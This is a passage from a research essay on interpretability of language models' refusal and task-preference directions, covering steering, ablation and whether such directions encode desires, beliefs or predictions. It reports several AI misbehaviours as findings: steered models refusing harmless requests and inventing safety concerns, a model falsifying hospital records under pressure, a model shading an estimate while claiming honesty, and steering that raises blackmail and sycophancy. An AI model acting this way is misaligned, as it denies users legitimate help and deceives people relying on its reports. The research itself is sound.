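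Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse call for opposite answers. A model ordinarily begins its reply to a harmless request with a word like "Certainly" and its reply to a harmful one with a word like "No". The reply inversion task swaps these. Each prompt contains a user's goal, such as making a cake, followed by a question about whether this could cause harm and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To answer that the request is harmful, the model must use the word it normally uses to agree.

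Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly", when they add it | "No", when they add it |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No", when they subtract it | "No", when they add it |

For the cake, adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as it should if the direction makes the model judge baking to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No". That result alone is weak evidence, since a direction with no influence on this task would also leave the answer unchanged. But the refusal direction does influence the answer for the bomb request, where it changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". A stronger judgement of harm would have the opposite effect, making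 the model more likely to answer that a bomb could hurt someone.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, but the answers don't quite establish this. Adding the refusal direction might make the model judge the cake somewhat more harmful while also pushing it more strongly towards the word "No", which would hide the change in judgement. Researchers could check this by using answer words unrelated to refusal, as in the "cedar" and "birch" test.

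Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran the task on newer models and counted how many replies changed. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the Llama result failed a control that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of matched size. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". The causal claim therefore rests on the Qwen model, where two thirds of the replies stayed the same.

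The strength of the steering may explain part of the disagreement. An earlier attempt with the unscaled difference between averages found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the size of the vector. Too little steering can hide a real effect, and too much can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to harm. A convincing version of the task would report the share of replies that change at several strengths, alongside the share for random directions of the same length.

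### Changing the goal

The reply inversion task is one case of a more general test, in which researchers hold the judgement fixed and change the model's goal. On the Humean picture, a judgement that a message is hurtful should make a model decline to write it, answer "Certainly" or answer "No", depending on its goal, whereas a fixed push towards "no" should have the same effect whatever the goal.

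Language models allow an unusually clean version of this test because an instruction that comes after the message can't change the message's activations. Researchers can therefore steer at the message's tokens alone and be certain of making the same change whichever instruction follows. In the table below, the message congratulates the colleague on her talk, and researchers steer upwards while the model processes it.

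| Instruction after the message | If the direction carries a judgement of harm | If it carries opposition to the message | If it is a fixed push towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the wording | The model declines more often | The model declines more often | The model declines more often |
| Answer "Certainly" if this would hurt her, otherwise "No" | "Certainly" becomes more likely | Little changes | "No" becomes more likely |
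| Answer "No" if this would hurt her, otherwise "Certainly" | "No" becomes more likely | Little changes | "No" becomes more likely |

Most steering experiments on refusal use requests like the instruction to improve the wording, which can't separate the three possibilities. The third instruction is used to check whether a direction that favours "Certainly" under the second instruction does so because of what the word means there. The predictions for opposition assume that opposing a message gives the model no reason to misdescribe it, and that the model doesn't infer harm from its own reluctance.

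A real direction may be a mixture, and the test can then estimate the proportions. Let *a* be the strength of the judgement in a direction and *b* the strength of a push towards "no". We can measure the effect of steering as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of agreeing words divided by the probability of refusing words. For an ordinary request, both components make agreement less likely. For the inverted question, the judgement favours "Certainly" and the push favours "No":

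change for an ordinary request = −(*a* + *b*)

change for the inverted question = *a* − *b*

If steering changes the log-odds by −1.2 for ordinary requests and by −0.6 for the inverted question, then *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9. A quarter of the direction's strength therefore comes from a judgement of harm. Researchers who recorded only the final answers would miss this, because the model still answers "No" about the cake. The calculation assumes that the components add together and that the judgement counts equally in both tasks. Researchers would have to check both assumptions, for example by testing whether different steering strengths give the same proportions.

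### Opposition or a learned response

The refusal direction makes models decline requests, as they would if they opposed them. But a model could also learn to produce refusing words in certain circumstances without being against anything, like Butlin's person conditioned to turn left at a junction. Three features of desire could distinguish the two cases: whether the state persists, whether it leads the model to use different means in different situations, and whether it depends on outcomes.

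The evidence on means comes mostly from the reply inversion task. In the comments on the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question about harm, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words the model learned to refuse with. Without the instruction to choose between "No" and "Certainly", the researcher expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

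Declining and saying "No" are different behaviours, but it is hard to find an outcome they share, so they don't clearly meet Ward's condition that a directive state can bring about its outcome in more than one way. A model that opposed helping someone make a bomb would have no reason to say that the bomb couldn't hurt anybody. The replies do share vocabulary, and when the prompt allows only two words, "No" may be the closest the model can get to declining. This evidence would therefore be stronger if the prompt also offered an explicit option to decline. If the model still denied that bombs are dangerous when steered along the refusal direction, opposition to harm would be a poor explanation.

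*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives another reason to suspect a learned response. It takes harmful training requests and removes the words that make them harmful, leaving ordinary phrasing. In the model's activations, the harmless requests it wrongly refuses lie closer to this phrasing than the harmless requests it accepts do. Training seems to have attached refusal to wording that merely accompanied the harm. A desire could also produce wrong refusals if it rested on a false belief about harm, but Zhao and colleagues found that the model's activations at the end of wrongly refused requests resemble those for harmless ones. If the model already represents such a request as harmless, a false belief doesn't explain the refusal.

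Mistaken refusals may also differ internally from justified ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and spread over more dimensions. Probes can distinguish the two types from the early layers onwards. Refusals may therefore involve several internal states, only some of which are learned reactions to wording, so it is risky to draw conclusions about justified refusals from mistaken ones.

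Nobody has yet tested whether the refusal direction persists in the sense that matters for desire. Chua and colleagues extracted refusal directions both from the prompt and from the first 32 tokens of the reply, and in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B the two point in similar directions. The model seems to represent refusal in the same way before and during its reply, but we can't infer from this whether a high reading lasts once the reason to refuse has gone. The "already done" test could show this if the user posts the humiliating message himself after the model has refused to write it. Researchers would need to compare this with a conversation in which the model had refused something unrelated, because a model that has refused once may simply keep refusing.

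Sensitivity to outcomes is easiest to test where refusing would do harm. Someone who tells a model about suicidal thoughts may be worse off if it declines to talk. A state that opposes harm should then favour a supportive reply that directs the person to help, while a learned response would produce the usual refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) says it is unclear whether generic refusal mechanisms drive refusals in these conversations. It also notes that studies of refusal usually measure whether a model complies, with little attention to the quality of what it writes. Measuring compliance is a poor test for opposition to harm, because a kind and careful answer and a dangerous one can both count as compliance.

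Reblitz-Richardson's experiments offer some indirect evidence about outcomes. OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of requests even at the most severe level of a scale that began with harmless ones, whereas Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten harmful requests. Opposition to harm should normally grow with the severity of the harm, and OLMo's refusals don't fit that pattern well. Llama's high refusal rate is compatible with both opposition to harm and a well-trained response.

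The same study tested what information refusals depend on. It used matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Part of the activation, defined by a set of directions for moral content, was copied from one request into the other. As the set grew from one direction to sixteen, the share of the full effect it reproduced on OLMo's moral judgements rose from 5% to 66%. For refusals, the share levelled off at around 24%. OLMo's refusals apparently depend on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of the information the model uses to judge right and wrong. However, the result comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Refusal may well be less of a reflex in other models. In Llama, the corresponding shares were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so its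 refusals draw on much broader moral information. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, refused all seven harmless requests after the researcher inserted reasoning that presented them as harmful.

Experiments on outcomes also need controls for steering itself. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), models steered along a pain direction were more likely to press a button again after a sham press than after a real one, as if seeking relief. The gap was 58 percentage points under the pain direction and 52 under a random direction, so almost all of it came from steering itself. A model steered along the refusal direction might likewise act differently when a refusal would cause harm, even if it isn't sensitive to the harm.

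These results favour the view that the refusal direction carries a learned response, at least in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied. A defender of a conative reading could say that it carries a simple instruction, such as "decline", which would count as directive content on the signalling view. But this instruction concerns the model's own reply, and someone could follow it without caring what happens to the colleague. Opposition to the humiliating message would have to be about her being hurt. If a model has such opposition, it could lie elsewhere in the network or be part of the harmfulness direction, which also leads to refusals.

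### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

The small cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions does not show that they are separate mechanisms. A cosine describes the geometry of one set of activations, and later layers can combine directions that are perpendicular at an earlier one. For example, if an activation has one coordinate *h* for harm and another *r* for refusal, and the next layer replaces *r* with *r* + *h*, then increasing *h* also increases refusal.

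*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found effects of this kind between pairs of perpendicular refusal directions. Ablating either one changed how strongly later activations aligned with the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, "representational independence". Two directions meet it over a set of layers if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged throughout those layers. The paper found several refusal directions that meet this standard, so the idea of a single refusal direction was too simple.

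If refusals depend on a judgement of harm, however, changing the judgement should change the refusals, and Zhao and colleagues found that it does. The hypothesis that one direction carries a judgement and the other a response therefore predicts a one-way dependence rather than full independence. Steering along the harmfulness direction should change both what the model says about harm and whether it refuses, while steering along the refusal direction should change only whether it refuses. The reply inversion task tests the prediction about the refusal direction.

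Reblitz-Richardson's results show that the angle reveals little about such dependence. The study compared two directions at the end of the prompt, the refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction fitted to whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of something.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and moral judgement | Moral judgement after ablating the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
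| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | Almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | Accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.604 |

The two directions are slightly closer to perpendicular in Llama, yet ablating the refusal direction impairs moral judgement only in Llama. Random ablations left Llama's accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage doesn't explain the fall. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal is determined at an earlier layer in Llama and depends on broad moral content, so the ablation also disturbs moral judgement. Whatever the explanation, Llama's refusal direction must affect more than whether the model produces refusing words. Judging that something is wrong is also different from judging that it could cause harm, and the ablation may affect one more than the other.

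Even the size of a cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a space of about four thousand dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 0.01, so 0.1 looks like a small but real overlap. But at the end of the prompt, the activations effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions, where the cosine between unrelated directions can easily reach 0.4, so 0.1 looks unusually low.

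How similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two are most alike around layer 12 and become less alike between layers 20 and 28. They report the same general structure in five families of models. Steering along either direction at layer 12 would also push the activation some way along the other, so a researcher working there might conclude that judging harm and refusing are one state, while one working at layer 27 might conclude that they are two.

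*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* provides evidence that doesn't depend on angles. It removed selected weights from models and found that the ability to produce harmful content can be separated from the ability to recognise and explain it. This supports a division between representing harm and acting, though producing harmful text differs from refusing to produce it. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two nearly perpendicular directions that control refusals for two categories of harm. One seems to combine detecting the category with choosing the words, and the other mostly concerns the words. Its researchers say they cannot yet prove that components with different geometry have different causes.

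The most direct way to separate the judgement of harm from the tendency to refuse is to steer the model along each direction in turn, layer by layer, and record both its refusals and its answers about harm. Those answers should be in neutral words such as "cedar" and "birch".

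## Testing whether the direction drives choice

A refusal can be a trained habit triggered by familiar wording. A choice between two acceptable tasks is harder to explain as a habit, because the model has to compare the tasks and has no stock reply. If a direction controls which task a model picks, and the value measured along it changes with the model's preferences, the case for calling it a desire is stronger than it is for the refusal direction.

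Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They call the direction they found a preference vector and set three conditions for counting it as an evaluative representation. First, its reading has to predict what the model prefers, even on tasks and topics left out of the fitting. Second, the reading has to change when the model's preferences change. Third, steering along the vector has to change what the model chooses. The vector met the first two conditions in both models and the third only in Gemma.

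### From choices to utilities

The researchers showed a model two tasks and told it to choose one and complete it, starting its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The tasks came from five public collections: real user requests, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that put a model's values in conflict. The model had to carry out the task it picked, so its answer was a decision about what to do and not just an opinion about which task was nicer.

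They then used the choices to give each task a number, its utility. The method is a Thurstonian model, which *Utility Engineering* (2025) had applied to language models' preferences. It treats the utility of each task as varying randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*², so that

P(task 1 over task 2) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. If both variances are one half, the denominator is 1. A task whose mean is one unit higher then wins 84% of the time, and a task two units higher wins 98% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the values of *μ* and *σ* that best reproduce the observed choices. In the team's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about 15 comparisons per task were enough, because an algorithm concentrated on pairs with similar estimates. Three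 repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

These utilities have no meaningful zero. Adding 10 to all of them would leave every predicted choice the same, so a low utility shows only that the model picks other tasks first. Similarly, someone who ranks eight flavours of ice cream may still like the one they put last. So a vector fitted to these utilities can't show by itself where liking a task less turns into being against it. Researchers could set a zero by adding a third option, to do neither task, and seeing which tasks lose to it.

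### Predicting preferences on new tasks

Gilg and colleagues found the preference vector by training a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of a prompt that contained only that task, with no other task to compare it to. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.95 for Qwen and at 0.87 for Gemma at the layer the researchers later used for steering.

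A probe could predict utility without detecting any evaluation. Gemma tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that recognised only the subject of a task would predict its utility fairly well. One check is to train the probe on all topics but one and test it on the topic left out. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the correlation for Gemma fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 under this test. Another check is to train a probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a vector summarising its meaning. The encoder makes no choices between tasks, so this probe shows how well utility can be predicted from the content of the task alone.

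The first encoder the team tried reached a correlation of only 0.35 on topics left out of training, and a reader objected that the encoder was far too small for a fair comparison. A larger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, came close to the 0.63 that the team had obtained from Gemma's activations before it was trained as an assistant. In the later paper, the preference probe still beat the larger encoder on both models, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the encoder's probe on the same utilities, and it may have picked up some evaluation too.

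The choice of tasks also affects the vector. When the researchers left out Alpaca, the collection of short instructions, and refitted everything, the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93), but the new vector lay about 45 degrees from the old one. As with the truth directions, the readings may differ less than one would expect from the angle. Still, another team using other tasks could find a noticeably different preference vector for the same model.

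### Changing what the model likes

The second condition requires the probe's score to follow the model's preferences when the task stays the same. The researchers put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before a task about cheese, then measured how much it changed the model's tendency to choose the task and the probe's score. In the earlier report, which covered eight subjects including cats, gardening and rainy weather, the two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about those subjects. A probe that only detected the topic of cheese would have given the same score after either sentence.

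A harder version of the test gives the model two conflicting tastes. The prompt describes the model as loving mathematics and finding cheese tedious, or the reverse, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the change in the probe's score still correlated at 0.88 with the change in the model's choices. The prompt doesn't specify which taste should win, so Gilg and colleagues argue that the probe reflects how the model itself resolves the conflict.

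The most fine-grained test uses a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changes. In one version the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in another the character finds them painfully dull. Both versions mention the talks, so a probe sensitive only to matching words would respond equally to both. Out of 50 tasks, the target task gained the most in score from the favourable version in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

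These results are good evidence that the vector carries an evaluation and not just a description of the task. They don't show whose evaluation it is, which matters because Gemma's readings for harmful and harmless material can swap when the prompt gives it an evil character. The results are also consistent with either a belief or a desire, since a critic can change her judgement of a film without ever wanting to see it.

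### Steering the choice

For the third condition, the researchers added the vector to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the words of the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, steering at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering also affects how Gemma responds to harmful requests and ethical problems.

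The effect was much weaker in the earlier report, where steering shifted choices by about 17 percentage points even though the researchers used only pairs on which the model's choices varied. Random directions had no average effect. The probe in that report came from layer 31, which matters because in the later paper steering works best between layers 17 and 26, peaks at layer 23 and collapses above layer 35. Prediction is best between layers 26 and 35. The probes also share a common direction only from about layer 26, so the vector that steers best may not be quite the same as the one that predicts best. Researchers who fit a vector at one layer and steer at another should report the angle between the vectors fitted at those layers.

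The size of the effect is also uncertain. The team chose layer 23 because steering worked well there on 50 pairs, and 38 of the 150 test pairs shared a task with those. They also chose the 6% limit after seeing the test results, and they describe the range as exploratory. These choices could not easily produce a swing from 0.01 to 0.99 if steering had no effect, but the swing might be smaller on new tasks.

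Steering only one of the two tasks moved the probability by about 50 percentage points. With two harmless tasks, almost all of this change came from steering the task down. Steering it up left the choice at roughly even odds. We would expect this if the vector mainly carried something like a warning, since a harmless task has no warning to remove. We would also expect it if harmless tasks already score near the top of the range that later layers respond to. Steering up a harmless task that the model tends not to choose, such as a tedious one, would help distinguish these explanations.

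In a further experiment, the researchers ran the model on a pair of tasks in one order, copied its activation at the token that ends the user's turn, and pasted it into a run with the tasks in the other order. Pasting at all layers reversed 57% of choices. Pasting at a single layer reversed more than half of them between layers 28 and 34, and almost none before layer 25 or from layer 35 on. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the pasted activation still reversed 31% of choices, compared with 84% in the matching test on the original tasks. The model seems to store both the position of its choice and which task it chose. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it fits a sequence in which Gemma marks the tasks' words with something like a value, then forms a choice, then writes the answer. Steering at layer 23 would act on the first step.

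### Sufficient but not necessary

Steering had almost no effect on Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, yet the largest swing across six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma at the same relative strength. Raising the strength as much as fortyfold didn't produce a clear trend. The pilot used only ten pairs. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and this can weaken single-layer steering. A better method might work, but so far the direction predicts Qwen's preferences very well without any evidence that the model uses it.

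Other directions in Gemma's activations also predict its utilities, which limits what the vector can explain. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted the utilities of similar tasks nearly as well. They could repeat this several times. Only the first vector worked well on topics left out of training, so the later ones probably relied on features of particular topics. Even so, they claim only to have found a direction that predicts and steers preferences, not the only one.

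The most important limit comes from ablation. When the researchers removed the vector from the activations at every token, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same on 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they ablated at layer 23, where steering works best.

The steering result shows that changing the reading is enough to change the choice in these conditions, but the ablation result shows that the model can make nearly all the same choices without that reading. Steering alone therefore reveals a way to change the model's choices but very little about how it normally makes them, just as testing a train's emergency cord reveals very little about how the driver stops at stations.

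A direction can also contribute to the model's normal choices without being necessary for them. Suppose ten directions each contribute 0.3 in favour of task A, and the model chooses A whenever the total is above zero and B otherwise. Removing one direction lowers the total from 3.0 to 2.7, so the model still chooses A. Steering the same direction by −6 lowers the total to −3.0, so the model chooses B. Ablation has no effect on the choice, even though the direction supplies a tenth of the model's preference. Both experiments would give the same results if the direction normally contributed nothing and later layers responded to it only when it was steered.

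*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related danger. Two parts of an activation can have effects that normally cancel. An intervention that changes only one of them alters the output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. The paper argues that this illusion is less likely when the intervention is on the activations passed from layer to layer, the kind Gilg's team steered. Exact cancellation also fits the ablation result poorly, because removing one of the two parts should disturb the choice as well.

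A very large effect also does not show that a direction is the right one. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study experiments that copy part of an activation from one run into another. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. In one example, copying a learned direction moved a small model's answer about three times as far as copying the whole activation did, so the rest of the activation must have moved the answer back by about twice the whole activation's effect. Effects larger than the whole arise mainly when researchers train the direction to have a large effect. The preference vector came from a probe trained to predict utilities, so its training did not reward large effects, but the choice of layer did.

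Researchers could test more fairly whether Gemma normally uses the preference vector by copying only the component along that vector. They would take it from a task that Gemma tends to choose and use it to replace the same component in a task that Gemma tends to avoid. The size of this change is realistic because the copied value comes from a real task. If the change shifts the choice a tenth as far as copying the whole activation does, the vector accounts for about a tenth of the activation's effect on the choice at that point.

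The ablation should also use a more sensitive measure. In the example with ten directions, the total falls from 3.0 to 2.7, which would never change the usual choice but might change a close one. Refitting the utilities after ablation would reveal small shifts. The control also needs work, because removing random directions disturbed Gemma's choices more than removing the preference vector did, with agreement between 75 and 97%. This is some evidence against the possibility, which the paper leaves open, that removing a single direction is too small a change to matter. Random directions may have had a larger effect because a few coordinates in large models hold very large values, which a random direction will usually overlap and a fitted probe can avoid. Researchers could check this by choosing random directions that remove as much of the activation as the preference vector does.

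In *Do bots feel bad?*, an outside assessment of both results, Williams (2026) distinguishes values that merely summarise a system's choices from values that generate them. He considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a language model has something close to the second kind. He concludes from the ablation that the team has found at most part of the mechanism. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a desire, because people often want something for several reasons and would make the same choice without one of them.

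### A desire, a belief about what is better, or a prediction

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an evaluative representation as a state that encodes how much the system wants something and helps to drive choice. It notes that desires, on many views, may need further properties, so an evaluative representation need not be a desire. The experiments show that the vector tracks something like value and can affect choice. They were not designed to test whether that value has world-to-mind fit.

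Suppose Gemma can either prove a theorem or write a product description, and the reading is higher for the theorem. The vector could carry a desire to prove the theorem, a belief that the theorem is the better task, or a prediction that the assistant will prove it. The belief would lead to the choice because the model generally picks what it takes to be better. Predicting an action and performing it are closer in a language model than in a person, because the model writes by predicting text, and a state that represents "the assistant proves the theorem" could cause the model to write the proof.

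Changing a model's choices by steering along a direction doesn't rule out that the direction represents a belief. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered along a direction that reads a model's judgement of a candidate answer. When the model replied "Yes" or "No", its verdict moved accordingly in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, while random directions had essentially no effect. This result is no reason to think the models wanted the answers to be correct. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, which is easier to explain if it represents some kind of approval or judgement than if it represents only a desire to do certain tasks.

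A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe detects what is likely to appear in the answer, which is a version of the prediction hypothesis. The author replied that the probe is applied to each task separately, in a prompt that offers no choice between tasks. This rules out a representation of "Task A wins", but not every kind of prediction. Each prompt asks the model to do the task, so the model may already represent whether it will comply. But willingness to comply can't fully explain the results, because steering works just as well when both tasks are harmless and the model is willing to do either.

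The effects on ordinary conversation are suggestive but hard to interpret. With strong downward steering, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. With strong upward steering, it turned down some work as beneath it. If the direction only encoded a prediction of compliance, steering upward should have made Gemma comply more. But when the researchers asked it to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, its answers ranged from 0 to 12, so the steering may have pushed the model into states it never reaches without steering.

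A better test of the prediction hypothesis would keep the task the same but change what the model predicts it will do. The prompt could say, before giving the theorem, that another assistant will prove it and that Gemma only has to file the request. This should remove any prediction that Gemma will prove the theorem, but a desire to prove it or a belief that it is a good task could remain, just as someone can still want an assignment that went to a colleague. If the reading stayed the same, that would be evidence against the prediction hypothesis. A drop would be less informative, because desires sometimes adapt to what is possible.

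### Changing the goal and keeping the valuation

All the choices behind the preference vector were made under one instruction, to choose a task and complete it. The task with the higher value was therefore also the one the goal called for, so these choices can't separate value from fit with the goal. Research on human decisions had the same problem until Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick sometimes the best and sometimes the worst of four consumer goods. People decided faster among more attractive sets when looking for the best item, but more slowly when looking for the worst. In brain regions known for tracking reward, activity followed how well the chosen item suited the current goal compared with the others, rather than how much more rewarding it was. The same regions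 also tracked how rewarding the set was overall, whatever the goal.

Researchers could repeat this with Gemma by telling it to choose the worse task before showing it the two tasks, then measuring the vector. If the tasks' readings keep their order, the vector represents a valuation that doesn't depend on the goal. If the order reverses, the vector represents something closer to "this is the one to pick", as the ethics direction seemed to do on opposite day.

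For steering, the instruction should come after the tasks, as it came after the message in the test for the harm direction. The table gives the expected effect in each case of steering upwards on the words of task A, assuming that wanting to do a task doesn't lead the model to overrate it.

| Instruction after the two tasks | The vector carries a belief that A is more worthwhile | It carries a desire to do A | It carries a prediction that the answer will be about A |
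|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one and complete it | A more often | A more often | A more often |
| Say which is more worthwhile | A more often | Little change | A more often |
| Say which is less worthwhile | A less often | Little change | A more often |
| Complete the less worthwhile one | A less often | A more often, against the instruction | A more often |

Only the first row resembles the published experiment, and all three hypotheses predict the same result there. Their predictions differ most in the third row. Asking only whether A is more "worthwhile" could miss the relevant belief, which might instead be that A is easier, more useful to the user or more proper for an assistant. Researchers would have to repeat the questions with each of these words. If steering changed the choice but none of the verdicts, it would be hard to defend the hypothesis that the direction represents a belief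 about what is better.

Researchers can also look for cases where a model's verdict and choice already differ. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built 248 scenarios and put each to a model twice, in separate conversations. In one scenario, a hospital employee called Dana can report an average waiting time of 38 minutes or adjust the records to show 29, which would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B consistently picked the honest figure. When told that it was Dana and had to act, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one time in five the model took an action it had judged wrong, which was more often than in matched versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap, but the study detected none in Qwen2.5-7B or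 two other models.

Researchers could fit a preference vector to OLMo's ordinary task choices and then measure it on Dana's two options. If the model enters the false figure but the honest one scores higher, the vector follows the verdict. If the false figure scores higher, the vector follows the choice, as a desire should. In the original study, the model reasoned in writing before giving its verdict but had to act with a single letter, and its actions moved closer to its judgement when it reasoned before acting. The researchers should therefore ask for both the verdict and the action without written reasoning. A high score for the false figure might also reflect a belief that lying is better for Dana, so they should ask the model separately which option is right and which is better for her.

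### Whether preferences motivate anything else

A person who wants something will normally work for it as well as choose it when asked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries, and the fitted values predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

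Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since they produced the preferred text 77% of the time when told that the competition mattered and that they had to perform well. On this evidence, the utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, not what they will work for. However, when winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse than when the prompt mentioned no outcome, winning only 40.5% of comparisons. They may have been opposing the harm, or the harmful wording may have disrupted their writing.

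Other experiments have found that preferences do affect behaviour outside a direct choice. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would lead to the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while stating that it was being honest. Several models, told to pick a leisure activity at random for a user, favoured the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

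The two sets of results are compatible if a model's preferences affect only some kinds of behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off decisions than in strategic games. So a vector fitted to one-off choices may describe preferences that have little effect on other behaviour.

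None of these studies of behaviour measured a preference vector, and most of them concerned outcomes in the world, whereas Gilg's team asked about tasks. To connect the two lines of work, researchers could first check whether the vector's ranking of outcomes matches the model's choices. They could then steer upwards on the words that describe the sponsor's project and have judges compare the essays. If Gemma picks that project whenever it has the choice but doesn't write a better essay to get it funded, the vector controls the choice without motivating the model to bring about the outcome.

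## Ruling out attributed, role-played and felt states

A direction can control a model's choices without encoding the model's own attitude. A waiter who knows that a customer hates coriander leaves it out of her soup, even if he loves it himself. Similarly, a high reading for the humiliating message could represent disapproval the model expects from the colleague's manager, and the model could act on that expectation. The reading could also represent the attitude of a character the model is playing. Or it could represent something closer to discomfort than to opposition. People often feel uncomfortable about things they want to do, such as giving a speech at a friend's wedding.

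### Whose emotion a direction represents

The most detailed evidence on attribution comes from *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Williams, they assembled short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, with a separate set for each of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's activations as it processed them. Each emotion's vector is the mean activation on its own stories minus the mean activation on stories about the other emotions.

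The vectors differ most along a line with joy and contentment towards one end and fear and sadness towards the other. Positions on this line correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are (their valence). The activations respond to facts as well as emotional words. When the researchers raised the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, the activations moved along the line as the dose became dangerous.

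Steering Claude along the "desperate" vector makes it more likely to blackmail someone who stands in the way of its goals, and steering along the "loving" vector makes it more sycophantic. Steering along either the "happy" or the "sad" vector makes blackmail less likely, so the pleasantness of an emotion doesn't by itself explain the effect.

These results don't show whose emotions the vectors represent. Claude uses one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The first set represents the user's emotions while the user is writing and the assistant's when Claude replies. Claude also uses these sets for characters in a story. The researchers found no significant representations used only for the assistant or only for humans.

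If models represent disapproval in the same way, the token at which researchers take a reading affects whose disapproval they measure. The user is the speaker at the last token of the request, and the assistant is the speaker a few tokens later. A direction for the current speaker's disapproval would give a low reading for a user who wants the humiliating message and a high reading for an assistant about to decline it. A researcher who attributed both readings to the assistant would wrongly conclude that its disapproval had risen.

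Williams suggests that the emotion vectors may function more like beliefs about what various individuals, including the assistant, feel than like emotions. Using the same vectors for the assistant and for others doesn't prove this, because human brains probably also use some of the same machinery for their own emotions and other people's. An emotion could be the assistant's own because of how later layers use the vector. Steele and colleagues found that the routing around a shared slot similarly separates what someone believes from what is true.

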